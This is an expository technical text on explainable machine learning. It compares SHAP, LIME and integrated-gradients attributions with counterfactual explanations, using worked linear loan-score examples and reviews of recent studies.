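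In the six-feature example, the maximally sparse counterfactuals change {x1}, {x2, x3} or {x2, x4}. The paper instead lists {x1, x2} and {x1, x3, x4}, which do not fit its own definition because setting x1 to 0 changes the decision by itself and any further change is superfluous. Those are the minimal sets of features that preserve the original decision if they keep their values. The correct sets differ in size, so "maximally sparse" does not mean the fewest changes overall.

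According to the theorem, BIN-CF-SHAP and Norm-CF-Freq are equal if every counterfactual in the set is maximally sparse. Suppose one counterfactual changes c features, and the features join in a random order, as in the usual SHAP calculation. Before any join, all the features have their counterfactual values and the decision is 0. An unchanged feature makes no difference when it joins, so it gets no credit. When the first of the c changed features joins, it gets its original value back, and by maximal sparsity this alone restores the refusal. That feature therefore gets the entire credit of 1, and the changed features that join later get none. Each of the c features is equally likely to be first, so each gets an average credit of 1/c. Norm-CF-Freq assigns the same credit, and averaging over several counterfactuals preserves the equality.

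The published proof uses symmetry between the changed features instead of a random order. It mistakenly gives the decision as 0 when all but one of the changed features are restored to their original values. By the definition of maximal sparsity, the decision is already 1 at that point. The features are still symmetric, so the theorem holds.

Maximal sparsity is sufficient for the two methods to agree, but not necessary. Suppose a model changes its decision once any two of three features change, and a counterfactual changes all three. One change is unnecessary, but by symmetry both methods give each feature a value of one third. Albini and colleagues state an exact condition for a single counterfactual, "equal maximal sparsity", and acknowledge that in practice it amounts to requiring equal BIN-CF-SHAP values for all the changed features. The condition therefore adds little to the statement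 that the two methods agree.

The theorem does not depend much on the Shapley value either. Because F is either 0 or 1, the features can be treated as voters whose coalitions win or lose, and game theory has several other measures of a voter's power. Albini and colleagues show that any rule that divides the credit equally in such a game also matches Norm-CF-Freq, including the Banzhaf, Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel indices. The Banzhaf value qualifies only in its normalised form. The unnormalised value is the fraction of coalitions of the other voters in which a voter is decisive, so three changed features get a quarter each instead of the third that equal division would give.

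### What the theorem matches

In the loan example, the nearest counterfactual of the applicant at (5, 3) is (3, 2). Changing only x1 moves her to (3, 3), where she scores 1, and changing only x2 moves her to (5, 2), where she scores 4. The lender still refuses her in both cases, so she needs both changes and the counterfactual is maximally sparse. BIN-CF-SHAP gives each feature one half because whichever is returned to its original value first restores the refusal. Norm-CF-Freq also gives each one half, because two features changed.

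The same happens for every linear score. The nearest counterfactual lies on the boundary, and returning feature i to its original value adds w_i² f(x) / ||w||² to the score. This amount is positive for every feature the model uses, so no change is superfluous. If the model uses d features, both methods give each of them 1/d, whatever the weights. For example, a model with weights of 100 and 1 gets the same explanation, (½, ½), as a model with equal weights.

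The two methods therefore agree only on which features change. The weights, (2, 1), indicate that x1 should move twice as far as x2, and their signs indicate which way. The common answer (½, ½) contains neither piece of information. The theorem holds in the case where the claim of Chapman-Rounds and colleagues is exact, but it applies to two vectors that no longer contain the direction. Albini and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They limit their analysis to importance scores and leave a possible connection between SHAP values and the distances between inputs and counterfactuals to future work.

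The agreement also depends on where the counterfactual lies. If the applicant goes a quarter further in the same direction, to (2.5, 1.75), the change in x1 is enough by itself, because the score at (2.5, 3) is zero. BIN-CF-SHAP then gives all the credit to x1, while Norm-CF-Freq still gives one half to each feature. A method that deliberately crosses the boundary by some margin, as the perturbation network of Chapman-Rounds and colleagues did on its digits, can easily break the condition. If the applicant instead lowers only x1, to 2.5, the methods agree again, but on (1, 0).

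### How much each redefinition changes

Albini and colleagues measured the effect of each step on HELOC, Lending Club and Adult, a dataset of incomes from the 1994 US census. They again used XGBoost models and the 100 nearest points of the other class. For each of these points, they found the closest maximally sparse counterfactual by exhaustive search. They then compared explanations of 1,000 examples using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two explanations rank the features in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

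Normalising the frequencies hardly changed the rankings, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between those before and after. Replacing the score with the decision had a modest effect, with a correlation of 0.89 using the original counterfactuals and 0.94 to 0.97 using maximally sparse ones. Making the counterfactuals sparse had the largest effect. The correlation between the versions with and without sparsity was 0.43 to 0.84 for the SHAP-based explanations and 0.03 to 0.77 for the frequency-based ones.

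A likely reason is that a real applicant nearby differs from the original in nearly every continuous feature, if only slightly, so plain frequencies are almost the same for all these features. CF-SHAP is less vulnerable because it queries the model about each change. Other measurements fit this reading. The researchers checked, for instance, how often changing only the top-ranked features was enough to find a counterfactual, and how often one remained possible with those features fixed. The SHAP-based methods performed about equally well on these measures, while the frequency-based ones varied substantially. The researchers warn against using frequencies as importance scores without a sparsity constraint.

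These results favour the view that the usual forms of the two explanations do not coincide. However, they concern rankings, and none of the comparisons used the vector from the input to its nearest counterfactual.

### Attribution along a path to a counterfactual

Given a counterfactual x', we could report x - x' as the attribution, much as Fokkema and colleagues do. There is a good reason to do this for a nearest counterfactual, which never changes a feature that the model ignores, since undoing that change would shorten the distance without affecting the prediction. Other counterfactuals can change ignored features. Suppose the lender's form includes a third feature that the score does not use, and we compare the refused applicant at (5, 3, 1) with an approved one at (3, 2, 9). The raw difference is (2, 1, -8), so the irrelevant feature has the largest entry in absolute value. Integrated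 gradients, with the approved applicant as the background, gives (4, 1, 0).

The raw difference between an input and a counterfactual measures how far each feature moves, in that feature's own units, but an attribution has to measure how much the move affects the model's output. Several recent methods compute the attribution from the difference by integrating the gradient along a path between the two points.

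*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) constructs the path and its endpoint together. It picks a reference example from another class and changes the input step by step so that its representation in the network's penultimate layer approaches that of the reference. Zhuo and Ge call the path GradPath and the endpoint GradCF. IG² then multiplies the gradient of the predicted class's score by each step along the path and adds up the results. Like ordinary integrated gradients, it has the completeness property.

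They also tried the raw difference between the input and GradCF as an explanation, on images of silicon wafers with manufacturing faults. It highlighted the faults but also had a lot of noise on irrelevant pixels. Multiplying by the gradient of the predicted class's score removed much of the noise, because this gradient is small where a pixel has little effect on the score.

For a linear score, though, the raw difference shows direction better. If IG² matches the score itself instead of a hidden layer, every step of its path is parallel to w, and so is the difference between the endpoints. IG² then multiplies that difference by w, feature by feature. This multiplication cleans up explanations of images, but here it removes the signs, because the results are proportional to the squared weights, as they are in CF-SHAP.

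GradCF need not be a nearest counterfactual either. Zhuo and Ge note that it violates the principle of a small change, and say it is neither a canonical counterfactual explanation nor an adversarial attack. Their tests mostly measure whether the attribution falls on the right part of an image. On ImageNet photographs in which people had marked the object, IG² scored 0.805 at separating the object from the rest, compared with 0.747 for the best alternative and 0.536 for integrated gradients from a black image. On the wafers, integrated gradients along a straight line scored 0.732 from a black image and 0.845 from GradCF. Following GradPath instead of the straight line raised the score only to 0.849, so by that measure nearly all the improvement came from the choice of starting image.

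The clearest case for such a background comes from medicine. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) consider recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, where disease can appear as the absence of a normal pressure pattern. A background of zeros matches the diseased region, so the factor x_i - m_i vanishes where the explanation should be strongest. They require the background to be a plausible image, close to the input, that contains no evidence of the disease, and generate one with either of two kinds of generative model.

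Geiger and colleagues prove that if the generated image differs from the input only in the features responsible for the prediction, integrated gradients assigns zero to all other features. This follows directly from the factor x_i - m_i, which is zero for those features, so the raw difference is zero there too. They also prove that when the counterfactual is imperfect, the error in the attribution is at most a constant times the distance between the generated image and the perfect one. A closer background therefore has a lower worst-case error, though not necessarily a lower actual error. In experiments on three medical datasets, they report that integrated gradients with the counterfactual as background did better than the counterfactual used directly as the explanation. We would expect this if the generators also change details that don't affect the classifier's output.

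A straight path also raises the question of how to divide credit for an effect that requires two interacting features. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) separates the change in score between an input and a counterfactual into parts due to each feature alone and parts due to interactions. The usual Shapley value splits every interaction equally. *Aumann-SHAP* instead divides each feature's move into many small steps, treats every step as a player, and adds up the credit for each feature's steps.

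For the interaction x1 × x2² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the equal split gives each feature a half. As the steps get smaller, Aumann-SHAP approaches 1/3 for x1 and 2/3 for x2, which is what integrated gradients gives along the straight line:

∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3 and ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3

A linear score has no interactions, so the method just multiplies each weight by the change in its feature. The new split changed the ranking of the features in 17 of 138 transitions from refusal to approval in a German credit dataset.

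In their heart-disease example, the sign of a feature's share shows whether its change added to or subtracted from the interaction, whichever way the feature moved. A negative share therefore doesn't mean the feature should be lowered. Between a healthy patient and a diseased one, cholesterol rises from 240 to 258, the maximum heart rate falls from 171 to 157, and a measure from the electrocardiogram rises from 0.9 to 2.6. The three-way interaction adds 0.0103 to the model's output. Cholesterol's share is -0.0044 although cholesterol rises, and heart rate's share is +0.0069 although heart rate falls.

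Belahcen and Mussard also tested raw differences on an image of a handwritten 1 and one of a 7 that differed in 109 pixels. They copied pixels from the 7 into the 1 in various orders and counted the edits needed for the classifier to give 7 a probability of at least one half. Copying the pixels with the largest differences first took 14 edits. The order based on Aumann-SHAP took 4, and the one based on the equal split took 5.

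This is a single pair of images, but the gap is large and depends little on how the method divides the interactions. It does depend on using an actual 7 as the counterfactual. If the score were linear and the counterfactual were the nearest one, the raw differences would be proportional to the weights and the contributions would be proportional to the squared weights, so both would put the pixels in the same order.

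## The view that they answer different questions

Mothilal and colleagues, whose frequency score Albini and colleagues later normalised, did not expect counterfactuals and attributions to match. In their account, counterfactuals mainly show whether a feature's value was necessary for a prediction, while LIME and SHAP mainly reflect whether it was sufficient. A value can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary, so the two kinds of explanation can disagree without either being wrong. Mothilal and colleagues recommend consulting both.

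### Necessary and sufficient feature values

The definitions come from Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causality, which looks for the causes of a particular event, such as one applicant's refusal. Take a lender who follows a rule instead of a score. An applicant may have a past default (x1 = 1), be unemployed (x2 = 1) or have no savings (x3 = 1), and the rule is

refuse if x1 = 1 and (x2 = 1 or x3 = 1)

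Mothilal and colleagues write the same rule as a linear score, 0.4x1 + 0.1x2 + 0.1x3, with a threshold of 0.5. Suppose we want to explain the refusal of an applicant who has all three problems.

A feature value is an actual cause of the prediction if, under some setting of the other features, this value gives the same prediction and a different value would change it. All three of her values qualify. Unemployment does, for example, because the lender would refuse an unemployed applicant with a past default and some savings but approve the same applicant with a job. A value is a but-for cause if changing it would change the prediction while the other features keep their actual values. Only her past default meets this test. If she found a job, the lender would still refuse her because she has no savings.

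A value is sufficient if it guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. None of the three is sufficient alone, but the past default and unemployment are sufficient together.

Few features of a real model are fully necessary or fully sufficient, so the paper uses degrees of each:

α = Pr(x_j = a is a cause of y* | x_j = a and y = y*)

β = Pr(y = y* | x_j ← a)

Here α measures necessity, β measures sufficiency, y* is the original prediction, and the arrow means we set the feature to a and let the others vary. If all eight profiles are equally common, β is ¾ for the past default, because the lender refuses three of the four profiles that include a default, and ½ for each of the other features. If we count only but-for causes, α is 1 for the default and ½ for each of the others. To explain one person's prediction, a counterfactual method also holds the other features at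 her own values, and α is then 1 for the default and 0 for each of the others.

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) instead places actual causes between sufficient explanations and counterfactual ones. On its account, sufficient explanations are of little use for guiding action once an outcome has occurred, because they leave out what would have happened otherwise.

### Whether attributions measure sufficiency

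LIME is linked to sufficiency through its regression. With yes-or-no features and equally weighted samples, a feature's coefficient is the share of samples with its original value that get the original prediction, minus the same share among samples without that value. Mothilal and colleagues therefore interpret the coefficient as an estimate of β(a) - β(a'). They also relate SHAP's average over coalitions to β, with an additional term for the comparison.

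But the subtraction matters, as two simpler rules show. One lender refuses applicants who have a past default and are unemployed, while another refuses those who have either problem. For an applicant with both, each value is necessary but not sufficient for the first lender's refusal (β = ½), and sufficient but not necessary for the second's (β = 1). Yet the LIME coefficients are all ½, since they equal ½ - 0 for the first lender and 1 - ½ for the second.

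SHAP gives the same result if the background is an applicant with neither problem. For two features its formula is

φ_1 = ½ [v({1}) - v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) - v({2})]

The first bracket tests whether the value produces a refusal by itself, which is sufficiency. The second tests whether the refusal disappears without it, which is necessity. The brackets are 0 and 1 under the first lender's rule and 1 and 0 under the second's, so the contribution is ½ in both cases. SHAP therefore gives sufficiency and necessity equal weight here by averaging them.

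*Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to power indices for explaining models, proposes a principle called "counterfactuality". It requires the sign of a feature's score to match the change in value when only that feature is removed from the full set, and the score to be zero if nothing changes. The Shapley value violates this principle for the second lender, because it gives both feature values a score of ½ even though removing either one leaves the refusal in place.

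### Testing the top-ranked features

Mothilal and colleagues tested their account on Adult and LendingClub, with eight features each, and on German-Credit, with 20. They explained 200 random test cases per dataset using LIME with its default settings and SHAP with the median of each feature as background. They generated counterfactuals with Wachter and colleagues' method and with DiCE, which searches for several counterfactuals at once and rewards differences between them.

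To measure necessity, they let the generator change only the feature that LIME or SHAP had ranked first, second or third, and recorded the share of the requested counterfactuals that it found. To measure sufficiency, they fixed that feature and let all the others change:

sufficiency = share found with every feature free - share found with x_j fixed

In German-Credit, no top-three feature had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%, while changing the features outside the top three changed the prediction almost every time. Sufficiency was near zero in Adult and German-Credit. In LendingClub, it stayed below 20% with DiCE, even for the credit grade assigned by the lender, which LIME ranked first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%.

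Part of this result comes from how the test counts. In German-Credit, it compares one feature with the 17 outside the top three. It also calls for up to eight different counterfactuals, and a feature with only two possible values can supply just one. The pattern across ranks is more informative. Features that LIME or SHAP ranked higher were generally more necessary, with one exception. But in two of the datasets, each of the top three features had almost no sufficiency. We would expect the opposite if attributions mainly reflected sufficiency.

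Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, ran a similar test by fixing one feature at a time and got a different result. Their method uses gradient descent to search for a varied set of plausible counterfactuals. A feature's importance is the size of the average gradient of the model's output over the steps of the search. They applied the method to neural networks that predict credit approval, obesity level and foetal health.

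With every feature free, the credit model gave the counterfactuals an average approval probability of 0.78. Fixing the least important feature, debt, reduced this only to 0.77, but fixing prior default reduced it to 0.37 and the search for a counterfactual failed. In the obesity data, fixing weight left the target class with a probability of 0.18. Prior default and weight are nearly sufficient for the original predictions, perhaps because each dominates its dataset. The obesity classes, for instance, depend on body mass index.

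SHAP chose the same top feature as GradCFA on all three datasets, although the lower ranks differed. Sanderson and colleagues consider those differences unimportant because the scores are small. The datasets have 14, 16 and 32 features, so three matches are unlikely to be chance, but almost any reasonable method would rank weight first for obesity.

A high score also doesn't mean that counterfactuals change the feature. Calm sleep had one of the two highest scores for foetal health, and holding it fixed generally made the search fail. Yet all five counterfactuals in the paper's example for one foetus keep the original value of calm sleep.

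### Rankings from sets of counterfactuals

Mothilal and colleagues calculated their change frequencies from sets of one to eight counterfactuals. They averaged these frequencies over the test cases, did the same with the absolute values of the LIME and SHAP scores, and calculated the correlation between the averages.

The methods agreed well on LendingClub, where the credit grade dominates. On Adult, agreement between frequencies and attributions fell as the number of counterfactuals grew. On German-Credit, the correlation between DiCE frequencies and either LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 for every number of counterfactuals tested, and sometimes negative. In 98% of cases there, DiCE's two most important features were the ones LIME ranked 13th and 18th.

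DiCE is designed to produce varied counterfactuals, which can explain some of this, since a generator that has to produce several different ones must eventually change less influential features. The method of Wachter and colleagues has no such requirement, and its frequencies correlated moderately with LIME and SHAP on German-Credit. Its frequencies correlated less with DiCE's than with the attributions, so the disagreement is not simply between counterfactuals and attributions.

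Other work confirms how much depends on the generator. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), counterfactuals for a biodegradation dataset changed an average of 1.7 features with DiCE, 10.1 with Growing Spheres, and 22.6 with the method of Wachter and colleagues. For a German credit applicant, Belahcen and Mussard found that different rules for dividing credit among features agreed on the top feature of any given counterfactual. But the top feature was the same for counterfactuals from Growing Spheres and a genetic algorithm, and different for the one from DiCE.

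Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In a case study by Mothilal and colleagues that used 222 features to predict hospital admission, LIME and SHAP had almost no correlation. In the same study, changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced nearly twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. Because attribution methods disagree with each other, a low correlation between a counterfactual ranking and LIME's is weak evidence that counterfactuals and attributions are different kinds of explanation.

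### Explanations that language models write themselves

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked three language models to decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. The models also had to score the importance of each attribute and write a counterfactual. The researchers then measured how much of the total importance fell on the attributes that the counterfactual changed:

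alignment = (sum of scores of changed attributes) / (sum of all scores)

Depending on the prompt, this share was 0.72 to 0.78 for one model, 0.28 to 0.43 for another, and 0.06 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B. The first two models are Claude-4.6-Sonnet and ChatGPT-5, but the paper is inconsistent about which is which. Its text attributes the highest agreement to Claude-4.6-Sonnet, while its chart headings attribute it to ChatGPT-5. The text's description of how each model responded to different prompts fits the chart only if we swap the headings. When the models scored and changed individual words instead of whole attributes, the share was never above 0.25.

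These numbers measure whether a model's account of itself is consistent, not the geometry of its decision boundary. The models could give either explanation without calculating it, and Teofili and colleagues conclude that none of them ran a formal attribution algorithm. Many of the counterfactuals also failed to change the model's answer.

Methods that query the model systematically aligned better. This is partly true by construction for one of them, CERTA, which defines an attribute's importance as the probability that changing it is necessary to flip the prediction. The alignment measure also depends heavily on how many attributes the counterfactual changes. A counterfactual that changes all of them scores 1 regardless of the attribution, and the nearest counterfactual of a linear score changes every feature the model uses.

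### Agreement on the top feature, the ranking and the direction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as a disagreement between two attributions. Twenty-one said that a different set of top features counts, 18 a different order among them and 19 a different sign. Almost none counted different numerical values, since 24 of the 25 thought values from different methods were not directly comparable. The researchers therefore defined separate measures for top features, their order and their signs.

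The claim that an attribution is the reverse of the counterfactual direction concerns the signs and relative sizes of all the entries together, which cosine similarity measures. Three pairs of made-up attributions show that the other kinds of agreement provide little evidence for or against this claim. Kendall's correlation here compares the rankings by absolute value.

| Two attributions | Same top feature | Kendall's correlation | Cosine similarity |
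|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 3, 2, 1) and (10, 1, 2, 3) | Yes | 0 | 0.96 |
| (10, 9, 2, 1) and (9, 10, 2, 1) | No | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| (10, 9, 8, 7) and (10, -9, -8, -7) | Yes | 1 | -0.32 |

In the first pair, the directions are only about 15 degrees apart although the rankings are unrelated, because the features that change rank have small values. In the last pair, the rankings are identical, but the vectors are more than 90 degrees apart. GradCFA's agreement with SHAP could be like that of the last pair, since GradCFA's score is the size of a gradient without its sign.

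Real attributions differ in similar ways. On credit-risk data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but Kendall's correlation was only 0.43 and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of giving a model age in ranges instead of exact numbers. SHAP's attribution to age changed by more than its sampling noise in all six planned conditions, while the feature rankings stayed nearly the same.

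Some features have no overall direction of effect on which an attribution and a counterfactual could agree. *φ-Table* (2025) used synthetic data in which some features had a linear effect and one had a symmetric, nonlinear effect. A linear surrogate recovered the signs of the linear features without error, but many of the features that SHAP ranked highly had no clear sign.

### The reply from the geometry

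Defenders of the identity can answer that most of these experiments do not test their claim, which is about a direction in a continuous space and the nearest counterfactual. Mothilal and colleagues used absolute values, included categorical features, and counted how often features changed in counterfactuals that DiCE was designed to make different from one another.

A worked example from Mothilal and colleagues supports this reply. The model predicts 1 if 0.45x1 + 0.1x2 is at least 0.5, both features range from 0 to 1, and the input is (1, 1). LIME scores x1 at 0.34 and x2 at 0.07, while DiCE's counterfactuals change them with frequencies 0.975 and 0.967. The paper presents these results as a difference between the methods, because the counterfactuals give x2 nearly the same importance as x1. But the shortest step to the boundary is about (-0.106, -0.024), and LIME's vector points within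 one degree of the opposite direction. The frequencies are nearly equal only because almost every counterfactual changes both features, and a change of any size counts.

SHAP's scores are less closely aligned with the reversed step in this example. With the training data as background, they are (0.69, 0.28), about 10 degrees from the step. With the median as background, they are (1, 0), about 13 degrees from it. The second result is also sensitive to the median of x2. If that median had been slightly below 0.5, neither feature could have produced the prediction without the other, and SHAP would have given each feature a score of 0.5.

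Necessity and sufficiency also leave out information that a direction contains. In the lender example, the score is 2x1 + x2 - 8, the refused applicant is at (5, 3), and we now assume that neither feature can be negative. Her x1 is necessary for the refusal, because lowering it alone can get her the loan, and sufficient, because it guarantees a refusal whatever x2 is. Her x2 is neither, because lowering it to zero still leaves her with a score of 2, and keeping it at 3 does not guarantee a refusal if x1 changes. Yet the nearest counterfactual lowers both features, in the ratio 2 to 1. These results are all consistent with the identity.

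Newer scores based on counterfactuals can have the same limitation. *CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025) generates some changed inputs that flip the prediction and others that do not. It estimates the distribution of each feature's values in the two groups and defines the feature's importance as 1 minus the overlap between the two distributions. The overlap is the same whichever group has the higher values, so the score cannot show which way the feature should move to flip the prediction.

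The reply defends the geometric claim but adds no evidence for it, and the main measured support remains the cosines on the half-moons data. It is also of little use to practitioners who read only the top of a ranking. Rankings could still refute the exact version of the claim. Two vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions have the same ranking by absolute value, so the features with the largest attributions would have to be the ones that the nearest counterfactual moves furthest. Mothilal and colleagues did not test this prediction, because they ranked features by how often they changed rather than how far.

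## Whether a contribution gives a direction

For a linear score w·x + b, the shortest step to a different decision points along -w. An attribution with its sign reversed therefore gives the counterfactual direction only if the attribution is a positive multiple of w. The gradient always meets this condition because it equals w at every input. Contributions also depend on the background, and they are positive multiples of w only in special cases.

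Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, argue that the boundary normal is the only vector that faithfully explains a linear classifier's decisions. They do not consider other vectors faithful, even though some may point in directions that raise the score. They list three quantities that recover the normal: the gradient, the smooth gradient (the average gradient over randomly perturbed copies of the input) and the integral inside integrated gradients. Their formula also allows for a constant added to every entry, which would turn the vector away from the normal, but for a linear score the constant is zero and all three quantities equal w.

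Integrated gradients multiplies the integral by x_i - m_i. In a linear model, this factor is the only difference between a contribution and a weight.

### The condition on the background

SHAP's contribution for feature i in a linear model is w_i (x_i - m_i), if the features are independent or we use the interventional version. For the contributions to be parallel to the weights, there must be a single number k such that

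w_i (x_i - m_i) = k w_i for every feature i

If w_i is zero, both sides are zero and the equation holds. For every other feature, dividing by w_i gives x_i - m_i = k. The applicant must therefore differ from the background by the same amount in every feature the model uses, and that amount must be positive. If k is negative, the contributions point toward the nearest counterfactual without a change of sign, and if k is zero, they are all zero.

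If the average applicant is at (2, 2), the condition holds only for applicants with x1 = x2 and both above 2, such as one at (4, 4). For any number of features, the applicants who meet the condition lie on a single line through the background in the space of features the model uses. The condition also compares differences across features, so changing a feature's units can change whether the condition holds.

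When the condition fails, the cosine similarity between the contributions and the weights measures by how much:

cosine = Σ w_i² (x_i - m_i) / [ ||w|| × √( Σ w_i² (x_i - m_i)² ) ]

The cosine of the angle between the contributions and the weights is the average of the differences x_i - m_i divided by their root mean square, with each feature counted in proportion to its squared weight. It equals 1 only if all the differences are the same positive number. The more the differences vary relative to their average, the larger the angle.

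### Three backgrounds for one applicant

The applicant at (5, 3) has a risk score of 5, and her nearest counterfactual is (3, 2), which doesn't depend on the average applicant. The table shows her contributions for three possible averages. The cosine is between her reversed contributions and the direction to the counterfactual, (-2, -1). The last column gives the distance she has to move in the direction of the reversed contributions before the lender approves her.

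| Average applicant | Difference x - m | Contributions | Cosine with the true direction | Distance to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (4, 2) | 1 | 2.24 |
| (4, 4) | (1, -1) | (2, -1) | 0.6 | 3.73 |
| (6, 0) | (-1, 3) | (-2, 3) | -0.12 | Never |

With the average at (3, 1), the differences are equal, so the match is exact. With the average at (4, 4), her x2 is lower than average, so it contributes -1. Reversing the contributions gives (-2, 1), which has the wrong sign on the second feature. She still reaches approval if she follows this direction, at about (1.67, 4.67), because the fall in x1 outweighs the rise in x2. But the route is 1/0.6 times as long as the shortest one, and she raises x2 from 3 to 4.67 for no benefit.

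With the average at (6, 0), the reversed contributions are (2, -3). A step by these amounts adds 4 to her risk score through x1 and subtracts 3 through x2, so it raises her risk by one point. The contributions still satisfy completeness because they add up to 1, the difference between her score of 5 and the average applicant's score of 4. Completeness constrains the sum of w_i (x_i - m_i), but the effect of the step depends on the sum of w_i² (x_i - m_i), and the two sums can have opposite signs.

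The same failure can occur when the lender would approve the average applicant, which may seem a fairer comparison than the average applicants at (4, 4) and (6, 0), whom the lender would refuse. Suppose the average is (2, 3.5), with a score of -0.5, and a refused applicant is at (1, 7), with a score of 1. Her contributions are -2 and 3.5. Moving along (2, -3.5) adds half a point to her score with every step, so she never reaches approval either.

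The problem tends to get worse with more features. Suppose a model weights all its features equally, the features are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, and the average applicant lies on the boundary. Among refused applicants, the mean cosine between contributions and weights is then 0.64 with two features, 0.26 with ten and 0.08 with 100, where the contributions are typically almost perpendicular to the counterfactual direction.

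### Gradient times input, and integrated gradients

Gradient times input multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's value. For a linear score this gives w_i x_i, which is SHAP's formula with a background of zero. The result points in the same direction as the weights only if all the features the model uses have equal values. With weights (2, 1), the result at (5, 3) is (10, 3), about 10 degrees from the weights, and at (1, 7) it is (2, 7), about 47 degrees from them.

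Zero often has no special meaning for a feature, and moving it changes the attribution. Suppose the lender subtracts 6 from every recorded x1. The score becomes 2x1 + x2 + 4, every decision stays the same, and our applicant is now at (-1, 3). Gradient times input now gives (-2, 3), the same contributions we got from the average at (6, 0). Her nearest counterfactual is still the same person, and the gradient is still (2, 1).

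Integrated gradients matches SHAP on any linear score, so it gives the same vectors as SHAP for each background in the table. A user who wants the direction can skip the final multiplication, which leaves the average gradient, (2, 1) in all three cases.

### Presence indicators

The condition holds if each feature records whether some part of the input is present and the background has none of those parts. Let z_i be 1 when part i is present and 0 when it is absent. Every z_i is 1 for the input and 0 for the background, so every difference is 1. In a linear function of these indicators, each contribution therefore equals its weight.

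For the contributions to match the weights, the indicators should cover only parts that the input has. Suppose a spam filter adds 3 for the word "prize" and 1 for "account", subtracts 2 for "meeting", and subtracts 1 from every score. A message with only the first two words scores 3. Relative to an empty message, the three words contribute 3, 1 and 0, while their weights are 3, 1 and -2. "Meeting" contributes 0 because it is absent from both messages, but adding it would make the message look less like spam.

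We can apply the same idea to numerical features by letting z_i = 0 mean the average applicant's value. With the average at (2, 2), this gives the same function as in the LIME example, -2 + 6z1 + z2. The closest point with a score of zero is at about z = (0.19, 0.86), which corresponds to an applicant at (2.57, 2.86) rather than the nearest counterfactual at (3, 2). The contributions do point toward the closest counterfactual, but under a distance that counts each feature's gap between the applicant and the average as one unit, whatever its size. A purely binary indicator also cannot take a value such as 0.19.

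### What LIME's coefficients measure

By default, LIME also uses indicators for tables of numbers, one per feature, which record whether a sample falls into the same bin as the original input. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, LIME creates a sample by picking one of four bins at random for each feature separately, then drawing a value from a normal distribution cut off at the edges of that bin. In their earlier analysis, they remark that binning loses "the obvious link with the gradient".

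LIME also gives less influence to samples with more features outside the input's own bins, but the default setting makes this effect weak. A sample with every feature in a different bin still has 51% of the influence of a sample with none. The fit therefore covers the whole range of the training data. If all samples have equal influence, the formula that Garreau and von Luxburg prove for large samples can be rearranged to

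coefficient of feature i = average output with feature i in its own bin - average output with feature i in the other bins

This is a contribution, and its background is the other three bins. It compares the feature's present range of values with those in the other bins, whereas a weight compares the feature's present value with a slightly different one.

For a linear score, the formula holds whatever influence LIME gives to distant samples, and we can relate it directly to SHAP. The difference between one bin's mean and the average of the other three is 4/3 of the difference between that bin's mean and the average of all four. Since the bins contain equal numbers of training points, the average of all four is close to the overall mean. The coefficient is therefore approximately

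(4/3) × w_i × (mean of the input's own bin - m_i)

This is 4/3 times SHAP's contribution with the feature's value rounded to the mean of its bin. The factor of 4/3 is the same for every feature, so it does not affect the direction. Default LIME therefore gives a direction under nearly the same condition as SHAP, and its signs can be wrong for the same reason.

For nonlinear models, the sign can also depend on how much weight distant samples get. Garreau and von Luxburg show this on a model of wine data, where changing only that weighting reversed the sign of a coefficient. They recommend giving distant samples substantial weight, because all the coefficients shrink to zero when that weight is very small.

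LIME measures weights when it does not bin the features. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, prove that if LIME keeps the numerical values and samples them from a normal distribution around the input, its coefficients for a linear model approach the model's own as the number of samples grows. The result requires many samples because LIME penalises large coefficients, and the penalty matters less with more data. Without a penalty, any d + 1 samples that do not all lie in one hyperplane would determine the d weights and the constant exactly.

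This is why the agreement with LIME that Chapman-Rounds and colleagues measured does not extend to SHAP. Their perturbations probably matched LIME without bins, whose coefficients estimate weights. Their paper also relied on Lundberg and Lee's family of explanations with binary variables for its link to SHAP, but LIME without bins uses numerical variables, so it falls outside that family.

The loan score is a counterexample. For the applicant at (5, 3), the perturbation computed with a linear surrogate is a multiple of (-2, -1). SHAP with the average at (4, 4) gives (2, -1), which cannot be reversed or rescaled to match that perturbation.

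### Recovering the weights

If we know the background, we can still recover a linear model's weights from its contributions. Ragodos and colleagues propose dividing each SHAP value by x_i - m_i. In the three-background example, dividing (4, 2) by (2, 2), (2, -1) by (1, -1) and (-2, 3) by (-1, 3) gives (2, 1) each time. The method fails when a feature has exactly its average value, because the SHAP value and the difference are then both zero, and close to the average it magnifies any error in the SHAP value. With contributions for many applicants, we can avoid this by plotting a feature's contribution against its value. The points lie on a straight line with slope w_i.

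People often summarise SHAP over a dataset by averaging the absolute values, because the signed values average to zero for a linear model. For feature i, this gives |w_i| times the feature's average distance from its mean. If all the features have the same average distance, the summary is proportional to the sizes of the weights, but it omits their signs.

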